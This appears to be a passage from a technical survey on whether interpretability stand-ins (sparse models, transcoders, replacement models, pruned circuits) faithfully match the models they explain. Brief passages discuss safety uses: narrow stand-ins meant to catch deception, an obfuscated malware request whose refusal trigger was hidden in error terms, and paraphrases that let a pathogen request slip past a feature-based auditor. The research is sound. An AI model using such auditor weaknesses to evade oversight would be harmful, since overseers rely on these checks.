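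The second demonstration used another sparse model bridged to the same dense one. In Python, "while True" should be followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. The chosen channel is strongly negative throughout lines that need a colon because they begin with a word such as "if" or "while". When the team gave the dense model "return True" and steered the channel towards its value for "while True", the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the quotation task. They say this is consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation, and they call the bridge results preliminary.

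The less of the sparse model's state the team had to translate, the more this result shows. Because the decoder is linear, if it reconstructs the dense model's activations well, translating the changes in all the channels at once would give the dense model roughly the state it has when given a single quotation mark, and it would then predict a single mark. The result is informative because one channel, which a person could label, carried enough of that difference to change the output. In the colon task, the chosen channel evidently carried less of what the dense model uses.

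Steering can also transfer between models that nobody trained to correspond. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering directions from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the eight-billion-parameter model to that model's own steering directions. Successful transfer therefore shows that two models respond to a similar signal, though they might produce it in different ways. To go further with the quotation task, a researcher could trace how the dense model writes the signal at the opening quotation mark, and ablate the translated direction to see whether the model still closes strings correctly.

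### A failure that carried over to dense models

Gao and colleagues offer two other signs that sparse and dense models work alike. One is that largely the same tokens are easy or hard for both to predict. This is weak evidence, because any competent model will predict a closing bracket more accurately than the name of a new variable.

The other test is more interesting because the team used a circuit to predict a failure. One sparse model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and uses the average to measure nesting depth. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has 0.1. But if the nested list runs to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02, well below the short flat list's. The circuit therefore implies that the model will close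 long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models.

Few people would have looked for that failure without the circuit, so its appearance in dense models is some evidence that they use the same method. However, attention in a dense model could weaken over a long list for other reasons. Changing the supposed depth signal inside the dense models while keeping the list the same length would help separate these explanations.

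The method is hard to use on large models mainly because it takes so much computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A year later, Barez and colleagues say that training still takes much more computing power than usual, and that it is still hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

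Gao and colleagues therefore propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They suggest that the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A narrow stand-in would take less compute to train, but someone has to choose the examples that define the range. If the original deceives people in situations that the examples leave out, the training does not require the sparse model to reproduce the mechanism behind that deception.

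Research in 2026 has mostly examined the sparse models themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms the main results but presents evidence that the circuits found by pruning these models don't reflect the models' real computations.

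Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in dense and sparse versions of one architecture, trained to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of the dense version and a version with 75 percent of its weights at zero overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. A fixed tie-breaking rule can select the same heads in both models regardless of what those heads do, which is another reason to compare the effects of interventions as well as lists of parts.

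### Removing sentences from the prompt

If one of the models is available only through a company's interface, researchers can't swap its activations, but they can still change its input. *Surrogate Fidelity*, from a team at Meta, did this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main dataset was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

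For each prompt x, the team measured the log-odds of the answer, ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no). They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change:

attribution of sentence i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

A sentence's attribution is how much the log-odds fall when that sentence is removed from the prompt, so a fall from 2.0 to 0.5 gives an attribution of 1.5. The team calculated r², the square of the correlation, for each pair of models. The median was 0.718 for log-odds and 0.451 for attributions, which means the paired models gave fairly similar answers but differed more in which sentences affected those answers. Measurement noise explains only part of the gap, since the team estimated that the highest r² noise would allow was at least 0.913.

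Part of the difference arises because the prompts fall into two groups, those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. Any two good models give high log-odds in the first group and low log-odds in the second, so their log-odds correlate strongly even if their confidence varies quite differently within each group.

| BoolQ prompts | Median r² for predictions | Median r² for attributions |
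|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each group the gap almost disappears, and on prompts that both models answer correctly it reverses. Models therefore do not always agree more on predictions than on attributions, and a single score for agreement on predictions is weak evidence of agreement on attributions.

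Models can have similar attention patterns but differ in how the text affects their answers. Among the five open models whose internals the team examined, the median r² for average attention patterns was 0.904, but one model's attention explained a median of only 0.2 percent of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence disturbed the models' final activations by similar amounts (0.843), but the models agreed much less on how far the disturbance pointed towards yes or no (0.201). Even if a sparse-attention model and its original attend to the same tokens, researchers still need to check whether those tokens affect both models' answers equally.

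These models were not matched on loss, and the open ones alone ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so differences in ability probably explain some of the disagreement. The closely related pair Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B may be a better guide to fine-tuned stand-ins. They reached 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions, and the attribution score is not far below the maximum that noise would allow. This is encouraging for a stand-in that starts from the original's weights, although neither Llama model had its structure altered for interpretability.

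Agreement also varied from prompt to prompt. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence in the passage that most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. Chance would give 29 percent, and choosing the sentence by word overlap gave 63 percent. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen was right only 47 percent of the time. The same approach could be used to find the kinds of prompt on which a stand-in's explanations hold for the original.

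Deleting sentences suits claims about evidence in the prompt, but the team cautions that it may not suit claims about circuits.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a hypothesis about the intermediate steps, and for many tasks nobody has one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without writing the algorithm down. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

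Nobody can list every model that uses a given algorithm, so the test generates a sample. It starts with a model whose circuit for the task is already known and changes components outside that circuit, so each variant should still use the same algorithm. The test then measures whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, each outcome should occur about half the time.

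Each of n rounds makes this comparison twice, starting once from each model. If s is the number of times that a model was closer to its own variant, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Over 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If a model is closer to its own variant in 110 of them, congruity is 0.9. If this happens in 190 of them, congruity is 0.1, and the two models probably work differently.

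Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflected how closely related the methods were.

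Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models. They suggest that on this task, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, using the smaller model as a stand-in for the larger one.

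This test is attractive for a rewired model because the original's own variants set the standard of similarity. But that standard depends on how strongly the researchers disturb the unimportant components. If the disturbance is too small, each model will be closest to its own variant, and even a faithful stand-in will score low. The test also relies on having found the right circuit, because a variant that lacks part of the real mechanism no longer uses the same algorithm. And because it compares representations linearly, it may, like CKA, miss a weak but important direction.

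### Several explanations can pass

Interventions rule out many explanations that ordinary inputs leave open, but more than one may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

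In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing. They also tested where two candidate algorithms might be implemented in the network, and found 159 places that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. The same interventions therefore supported incompatible accounts of one network.

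The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a language model that uses the same components for many tasks may be less ambiguous than these networks. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network trained on handwritten digits. Sheng and Fu also cite recent work that found several quite different circuits for a single task in a language model.

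Even if the original and the rewired model both pass the tests for the same algorithm, they may work differently, because each might also pass the tests for some other algorithm. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to predict behaviour and allow control. This seems reasonable for many uses of a stand-in. A researcher who wants to know what will happen when they remove a component from the original needs the effects to match, but doesn't need a unique description of either model. The ambiguity matters more for a claim such as "the original has no other way to do this", because the researcher may have missed another circuit that does it.

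### When the map does the work

The alignment map creates a further problem, because a sufficiently complicated map can do the algorithm's calculation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that a layer's activations still contain all the information in the prompt, and that for each possible output, some state of the layer would produce it. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer from the activations and put the layer into a state that gives that answer.

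Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks were common. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics replied that with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any system would qualify. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to decide which mappings to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction.

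The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. With flexible maps, they reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models with random, untrained weights. These maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy rising roughly as the model learned the task. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

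*Parasite Features* shows how a linear map can go wrong. Suppose a layer contains a number *a* that records the subject's gender but that nothing later uses, and a number *b* that determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man" gives *a* = −3 and "the woman" gives *a* = 3. Both are singular, so *b* = −1 for each. Now suppose the map's two coordinates are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and we copy only *a* + *b* from "the woman" into "the man".

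| | a | b | a + b | a − b | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

The swap makes the verb plural even though the model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The map has connected a direction that separates the two prompts to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They trained a map that produced this gender effect in Pythia-1B.

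The team also found a misleading result that researchers might have believed. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, but rotations fail to find a carry in it. When the team let the map stretch and skew just two coordinates after the rotation, they could use it to control the supposed carry. Yet ablating those two dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with about 99.1 percent after ablating random dimensions. The carry signal could change the answer, but the ablation is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on it. This isn't proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for an ablation.

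### Restricting the map

A researcher comparing a rewired model with its original should use the simplest map that works, because a simple map is less able to do the task itself. For a fine-tuned stand-in, as with stitching, the researcher can first try copying activations across without a map. If that fails, they can try a rotation, and then a general linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, so the researcher should at least report how the result changes with the kind of map.

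The map should also work on inputs that weren't used to fit it. When the Mary-and-John experiment used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible map's accuracy dropped sharply. For the carry, a researcher might fit the map on some pairs of digits and test it on others. This would be a good way to detect memorisation but a poor way to detect parasite features, because the team found those even with held-out test data.

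A successful intervention is also stronger evidence if the bridge that maps between the models was not trained to make it succeed. Gao and colleagues trained their bridges to reproduce activations and predictions on ordinary code, and only afterwards used them for steering. Such a bridge is less likely to link a direction that has no effect on the output to one that does than a bridge trained to produce the right answer after each swap. It still needs checking, because two signals that usually occur together in the training text could share a channel.

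The map should fail on some controls. One is an untrained network, as with stitching, and another is an algorithm that no sensible model would use. In Llama, the parasitic map could turn the carry signal into a change of some amount other than ten, which no method of addition would require.

The last check is to ablate the matched direction in the original and the stand-in, on the inputs the claim covers. If the stand-in can no longer do the task but the original's performance barely drops, the map provides a way to control the original's answer but does not identify the mechanism that normally produces it.

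## Stand-ins made by replacing layers or pruning to a circuit

Instead of retraining a whole model, a researcher can change only part of it, either by replacing the layers that are hard to read with imitations or by deleting whatever a task doesn't seem to need. The remaining weights stay as they were. But training still produces the imitations and chooses what to delete, and it can reach its target in ways the original does not, so the result may not be just a simplified version of the original.

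### Transcoders and the models built from them

The usual candidates for replacement are the MLP layers, whose neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imitated each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider layer that uses only a few of its units at a time. For an MLP input x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and then TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

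Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature's encoder vector, its row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate it. Its decoder vector, its column of W_dec, is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the second term adds up the activations and pushes most of them to zero.

A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input, so its features only describe a layer's activations. A transcoder learns to imitate what the layer does, and it can produce the right output by a different computation. Olah writes that researchers, Olah included, underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders.

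In return, the connections between features become simple. If an earlier feature has activation z and decoder vector d, and a later one has encoder vector e, the earlier feature contributes z(d · e) to the later one at the same token. The factor d · e is the same for every prompt, so researchers can read part of the circuit directly from the weights. For example, the weights of one GPT-2 feature linked it most strongly to tokens such as "owsky" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish surnames.

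Dunefsky and colleagues tested a transcoder's fidelity by replacing the MLP with it and measuring how much the model's average loss rose. This test also compares models by loss, so it has the same weakness as the other loss comparisons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs at once. They used the cross-layer transcoders introduced earlier, in which features at one layer can also write to later ones. The imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output is

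ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} is their decoder for layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty. Substituting these imitations for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*.

The largest replacement model for an 18-layer transformer, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test was hard because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors also build up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, and training never included such inputs.

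*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The prompts came from a study of how AI agents use memory, so the difference between the two figures is a poor measure of progress.

Good imitations of single layers do not guarantee a good replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes *reconstruction*, how closely each imitation matches its layer's output, from *replacement*, how closely the whole altered model matches the original. The paper compared transcoders with several alternatives built from the model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two alternatives, but the model using transcoders had a substantially higher KL divergence from the original than the model using any of the alternatives. Presumably some errors disturb later layers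 much more than others of the same size.

### An exact match on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* that matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalisation layers. The local model reuses these recorded values. It also adds an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce:

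error_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

If the MLP adds 5.0 in some direction and the features account for 4.6, the error term adds the other 0.4. Every later activation and the final output then match the original model's.

The agreement would be just as exact if the features accounted for nothing and the error term supplied all 5.0, so an exact match on one prompt is no evidence that the features are right. It is more useful to measure the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back through features to the input tokens rather than to an error term. On one example prompt, this share was 61 percent with cross-layer transcoders and 37 percent with ordinary per-layer transcoders.

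The error terms can hide what a safety researcher wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost everything active at the request's tokens was an error term, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They think this is unsurprising, because the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training text.

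The local model also can't explain where attention goes, because it reuses the recorded attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the local model shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention went there, which is the interesting part of an induction circuit.

A better test is to make the same change in the local model and the original and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found reasonable agreement one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two effects and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. They suspect the frozen divisors explain much of the error in the size of the effects. In a separate test, they ablated features in the original and measured the effects on later features. The link strengths in the local model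 had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a well-known test of a replacement model. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin, and the replacement model shows a "Texas" feature active before the answer. When researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and put in one for California, the answer became Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld call this the best available standard, because the result comes from the original model and a poor stand-in would tend to predict effects that never appear there. They add that the features still belong to the transcoder, so the test reduces the problem of studying a substitute without removing it.

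They also object that researchers count a cross-layer transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the original's. The objection is fair if only the final predictions have to match, but the transcoder also has to reproduce the output of every MLP.

### What the training target leaves free

A stand-in trained only on the final prediction can use any intermediate activations that produce the right output. Training it to match the original at every layer leaves it much less freedom, because the two models can then differ only in how they compute each layer's output from the previous layer's.

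Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared these two kinds of target directly. They inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway through GPT-2 small, so that the later layers received its output in place of the original activations a. The weights of GPT-2 stayed fixed. All three kinds of autoencoder had a sparsity penalty, and they differed in what else training minimised:

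local: ‖a − SAE(a)‖²

end-to-end: the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the autoencoder

end-to-end with downstream reconstruction: the same KL divergence, plus the squared error in the activations of every later layer

The team then picked one autoencoder of each kind with a similar effect on GPT-2's loss.

| Autoencoder | Rise in loss (nats) | Features active per token | Features in use overall |
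|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The local and end-to-end autoencoders matched on loss to within 0.001 nats, and the end-to-end version needed fewer than half as many active features. But the end-to-end version reproduced the original model's activations much less accurately than the local one at every later layer. The later layers had identical weights in both cases, so the same layers made equally good predictions from different activations. Local autoencoders learned similar features from one seed to another, but two end-to-end autoencoders trained with different seeds learned quite different ones, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same outputs.

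This is unusually clean evidence that matching the loss does not constrain the intermediate steps, because the only change was one inserted module. It also shows why people would still want to train on the output, since the local autoencoder has to use features for variation that hardly affects the predictions.

The third kind gets most of both advantages. Its errors in later layers were extremely similar to the local autoencoder's, its features were stable across seeds, and it still needed far fewer of them. Training on the whole network took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The downstream terms don't apply to the layer where the autoencoder sits, so it can drop a direction there that later layers barely use. The team found an example of this. Dropping the direction is sensible if it is unimportant, but if it matters only on rare inputs, none of the three targets protects it much.

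### A memorised answer inside a single step

Matching every layer leaves less room for a different method, but some remains. Olah shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector, which it can do with two ReLU units per entry:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each entry is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these units.

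Olah then made 5 percent of the training examples identical. The repeated point p has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that contributes

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p · x is 3 at the repeated point, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature correctly outputs p. The transcoder uses one active feature at this point instead of the three that a faithful solution needs, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The ordinary features for those three entries also shift so that they stay off at p. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original layer treats p specially.

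The mistake shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.9, the original's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorising feature on its own gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because it treats the three entries as a unit.

The Jacobian of a layer records these responses. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. For the first three entries at p, the Jacobians are

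| | Original | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. Here that would be 6, although the outputs at p are perfect. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a real model, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors v instead:

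average over v of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

This takes much less compute than the full penalty and equals it on average, up to a constant. In the toy example, it removed the memorising feature, but some of the remaining features stayed slightly rotated.

Olah lists two problems with training a transcoder to match the original's Jacobian. The transcoder could gain units with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian but are rarely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be the wrong goal if the original stores features in superposition. When one feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, the Jacobian contains one large effect and nine small ones that have nothing to do with that feature. Forcing a transcoder to copy the small effects would make it harder to interpret.

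Matching Jacobians across a whole model also can't show that the stand-in computes its output in the same steps as the original. A Jacobian depends only on a function's inputs and outputs, so two programs that compute the same function in different steps have the same Jacobian everywhere. Jacobian matching is informative for a transcoder because the layer it replaces is a single step.

Olah calls the whole note very preliminary. In the toy model, features that memorise formed when the product of repetition and sparsity pressure was high enough. Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and standard notices.

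### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders relax the one-step constraint by letting a feature that reads at an early layer write directly into the output of a much later one. This is meant to shorten circuits. On the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed that path into features at layer 1.

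Ameisen and colleagues point out the risk in this example. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the original model does work through this reinforcement, the graph's shorter account is unfaithful.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training rewards such shortcuts. Its main example is a small network with hand-set weights. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the network should output 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs with four units:

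ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so it responds only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A researcher who trusted this circuit would wrongly expect the real network to give the same answer even if its second layer could no longer read the first layer's results.

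The team traces the problem to the sparsity penalty, which measures a feature's decoder by the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 in each, the joined vector has length 3. Nine separate features, each writing one such vector, would have a total length of 9. Adding decoder vectors to an existing feature therefore raises the penalty less than adding new features, and training tends to shift computation into early features that are already active.

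Real models show signs of the same thing. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

The two methods also gave different explanations of a prediction by the open model Gemma 2 2B. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell". The cross-layer circuit looked like pure memorisation, with token features linked almost directly to the answer. The circuit from the ordinary transcoders suggested that a general mechanism for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with a memorised correction. Adjusting the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the team had invented, so the model seems to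 use something like them. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the team accepts that the memorisation account might be right.

One reader of an early version asked for inputs on which the toy shortcut gives the wrong output, since an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. Such an input is easy to construct for a simple shortcut that has one unit, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), for each combination that should give 1. This shortcut agrees with the original on all 16 inputs, but if a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

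Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than agreement on unfamiliar inputs, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The reader's standard is enough for predicting outputs, but predicting the effect of an intervention calls for Lange's, since the shortcut gives the wrong result for an ablation even on the original 16 inputs.

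It isn't clear how to fix the problem. The most direct remedy would be to penalize each layer's decoder separately, but another reader had tried this on a transcoder for the Qwen 3 models and found little change in how active features were distributed across layers. So the geometry of the penalty may be only part of the explanation.

### Paraphrases and certified error bounds

A replacement model can also mislead when the wording of a prompt changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. The most active features describe the pathogen, so an auditor relying on them would block the request. After a small paraphrase, the most active features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

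Ladner and Althoff tested this on published transcoders and sparse autoencoders for five families of open models. They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. The index is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so if ten features are in both, it is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Average overlap across layers | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
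|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoders | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B transcoders | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

These figures come from a search for damaging paraphrases, so a better search could find still lower overlaps.

A change in features doesn't show that a transcoder is unfaithful, because if the paraphrase changes what the original MLP does, a faithful imitation has to change too. Ladner and Althoff make this point themselves, and found that GPT-2's top prediction changed in 21 percent of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. The changed features are a problem for an auditor either way, but only a comparison with the original on the same paraphrases can show whether the transcoder is unfaithful.

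Their second experiment makes that comparison and gives a guarantee. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP over a region 𝓗 of possible activations if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ for every h in 𝓗

The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The region includes the activations produced by the collected paraphrases and everything in between. Software for verifying neural networks then proves an upper limit on the worst-case error, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. If the search finds an error of 0.7 and the software proves that no error exceeds 1.0, the worst-case error is between 0.7 and 1.0. Testing sample sentences, however many, could give only the lower limit.

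On GPT-2, the proven limits on error grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. At layer 1, the limit for the autoencoder was typically below 1, but errors of that size were still comparable to the changes that paraphrasing caused in the residual stream. The lower limits on error also rose, which shows that the later layers are worse and that overestimates by the software don't fully explain the increase.

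Ladner and Althoff then retrained an autoencoder for layer 6, adding the error over the whole region to the training loss. The proven limit fell by about 90 percent, and the autoencoder also used fewer features at a time. Yet they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay active under every paraphrase. They attribute this mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself, which seems reasonable because the autoencoder now follows the model much more closely.

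The guarantees cover one layer at a time. To certify a whole replacement model, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the region checked for the next layer, and for the layer-6 autoencoder that region was about five times too small. A small δ limits only the error in a layer's output, so some features may still not correspond to anything the original uses.

### Pruning a model to a circuit

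Pruning is a way to look for the smallest part of a model that can still do a task. It adds no new layers, and the part that remains becomes a stand-in for the whole model. Gao and colleagues used pruning to find circuits in their weight-sparse transformers. A finding from such a circuit can explain an ordinary dense model only if it carries over from the circuit to the whole sparse model, and from the sparse model to the dense one.

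They attach a number τᵢ to every node, where a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node stays if its τᵢ is positive. Otherwise its value is fixed at its average over the training text. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights alone, minimising

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

The choice between keeping and deleting is abrupt, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent. The team therefore uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve, instead. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer.

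The team searched thoroughly, running 256 rounds of pruning with different settings for each model and task. They also rescaled the pruned model's final scores to correct its confidence, though they say it is unclear whether that is principled in general. This procedure produced the circuits that were 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one of comparable pretraining loss. As with Draye and colleagues' smaller attention circuits, the difference in size doesn't show that the dense model contains the same circuit.

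Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. Performance collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. They accept that fixing nodes at their averages is a weak test of whether those nodes matter. The circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, which gives each supposedly irrelevant node a value it took on other, randomly chosen text and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent.

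### Circuits that the pruning creates

The LessWrong replication from the previous section looked for cases where the pruned circuit misrepresents the sparse model it came from. It trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them on three small language tasks. In one task, the model reads a clause about someone named Leo or Rita and has to continue with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this.

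In the next experiment, the correct answers were changed to nonsense. The model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no model would learn from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The nonsense circuit was three times larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but finding a small circuit that performs a task does not prove that the full model performs it that way, or at all.

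Deletion can create new behaviour because the parts of a network often have opposing effects. Suppose four nodes change the score of "is" relative to "he" by +3, +2, −4 and −6. The total is −5, so the full model scores "he" higher. A mask that deletes the last two nodes leaves +5, so the pruned model scores "is" higher. With many nodes to choose from, training can find such combinations for many kinds of targets. Earlier researchers had even found masks that made vision networks with random weights perform well.

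Some nodes also changed roles. In a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", one node was active for male names in the full model but for female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. Elsewhere, an attention head in the full model attended strongly from the last word to the name. Its pruned version attended equally to every position, and still worked because the values it collected were close to zero everywhere except at names. Pruning had removed a name-finding step that the full model evidently used.

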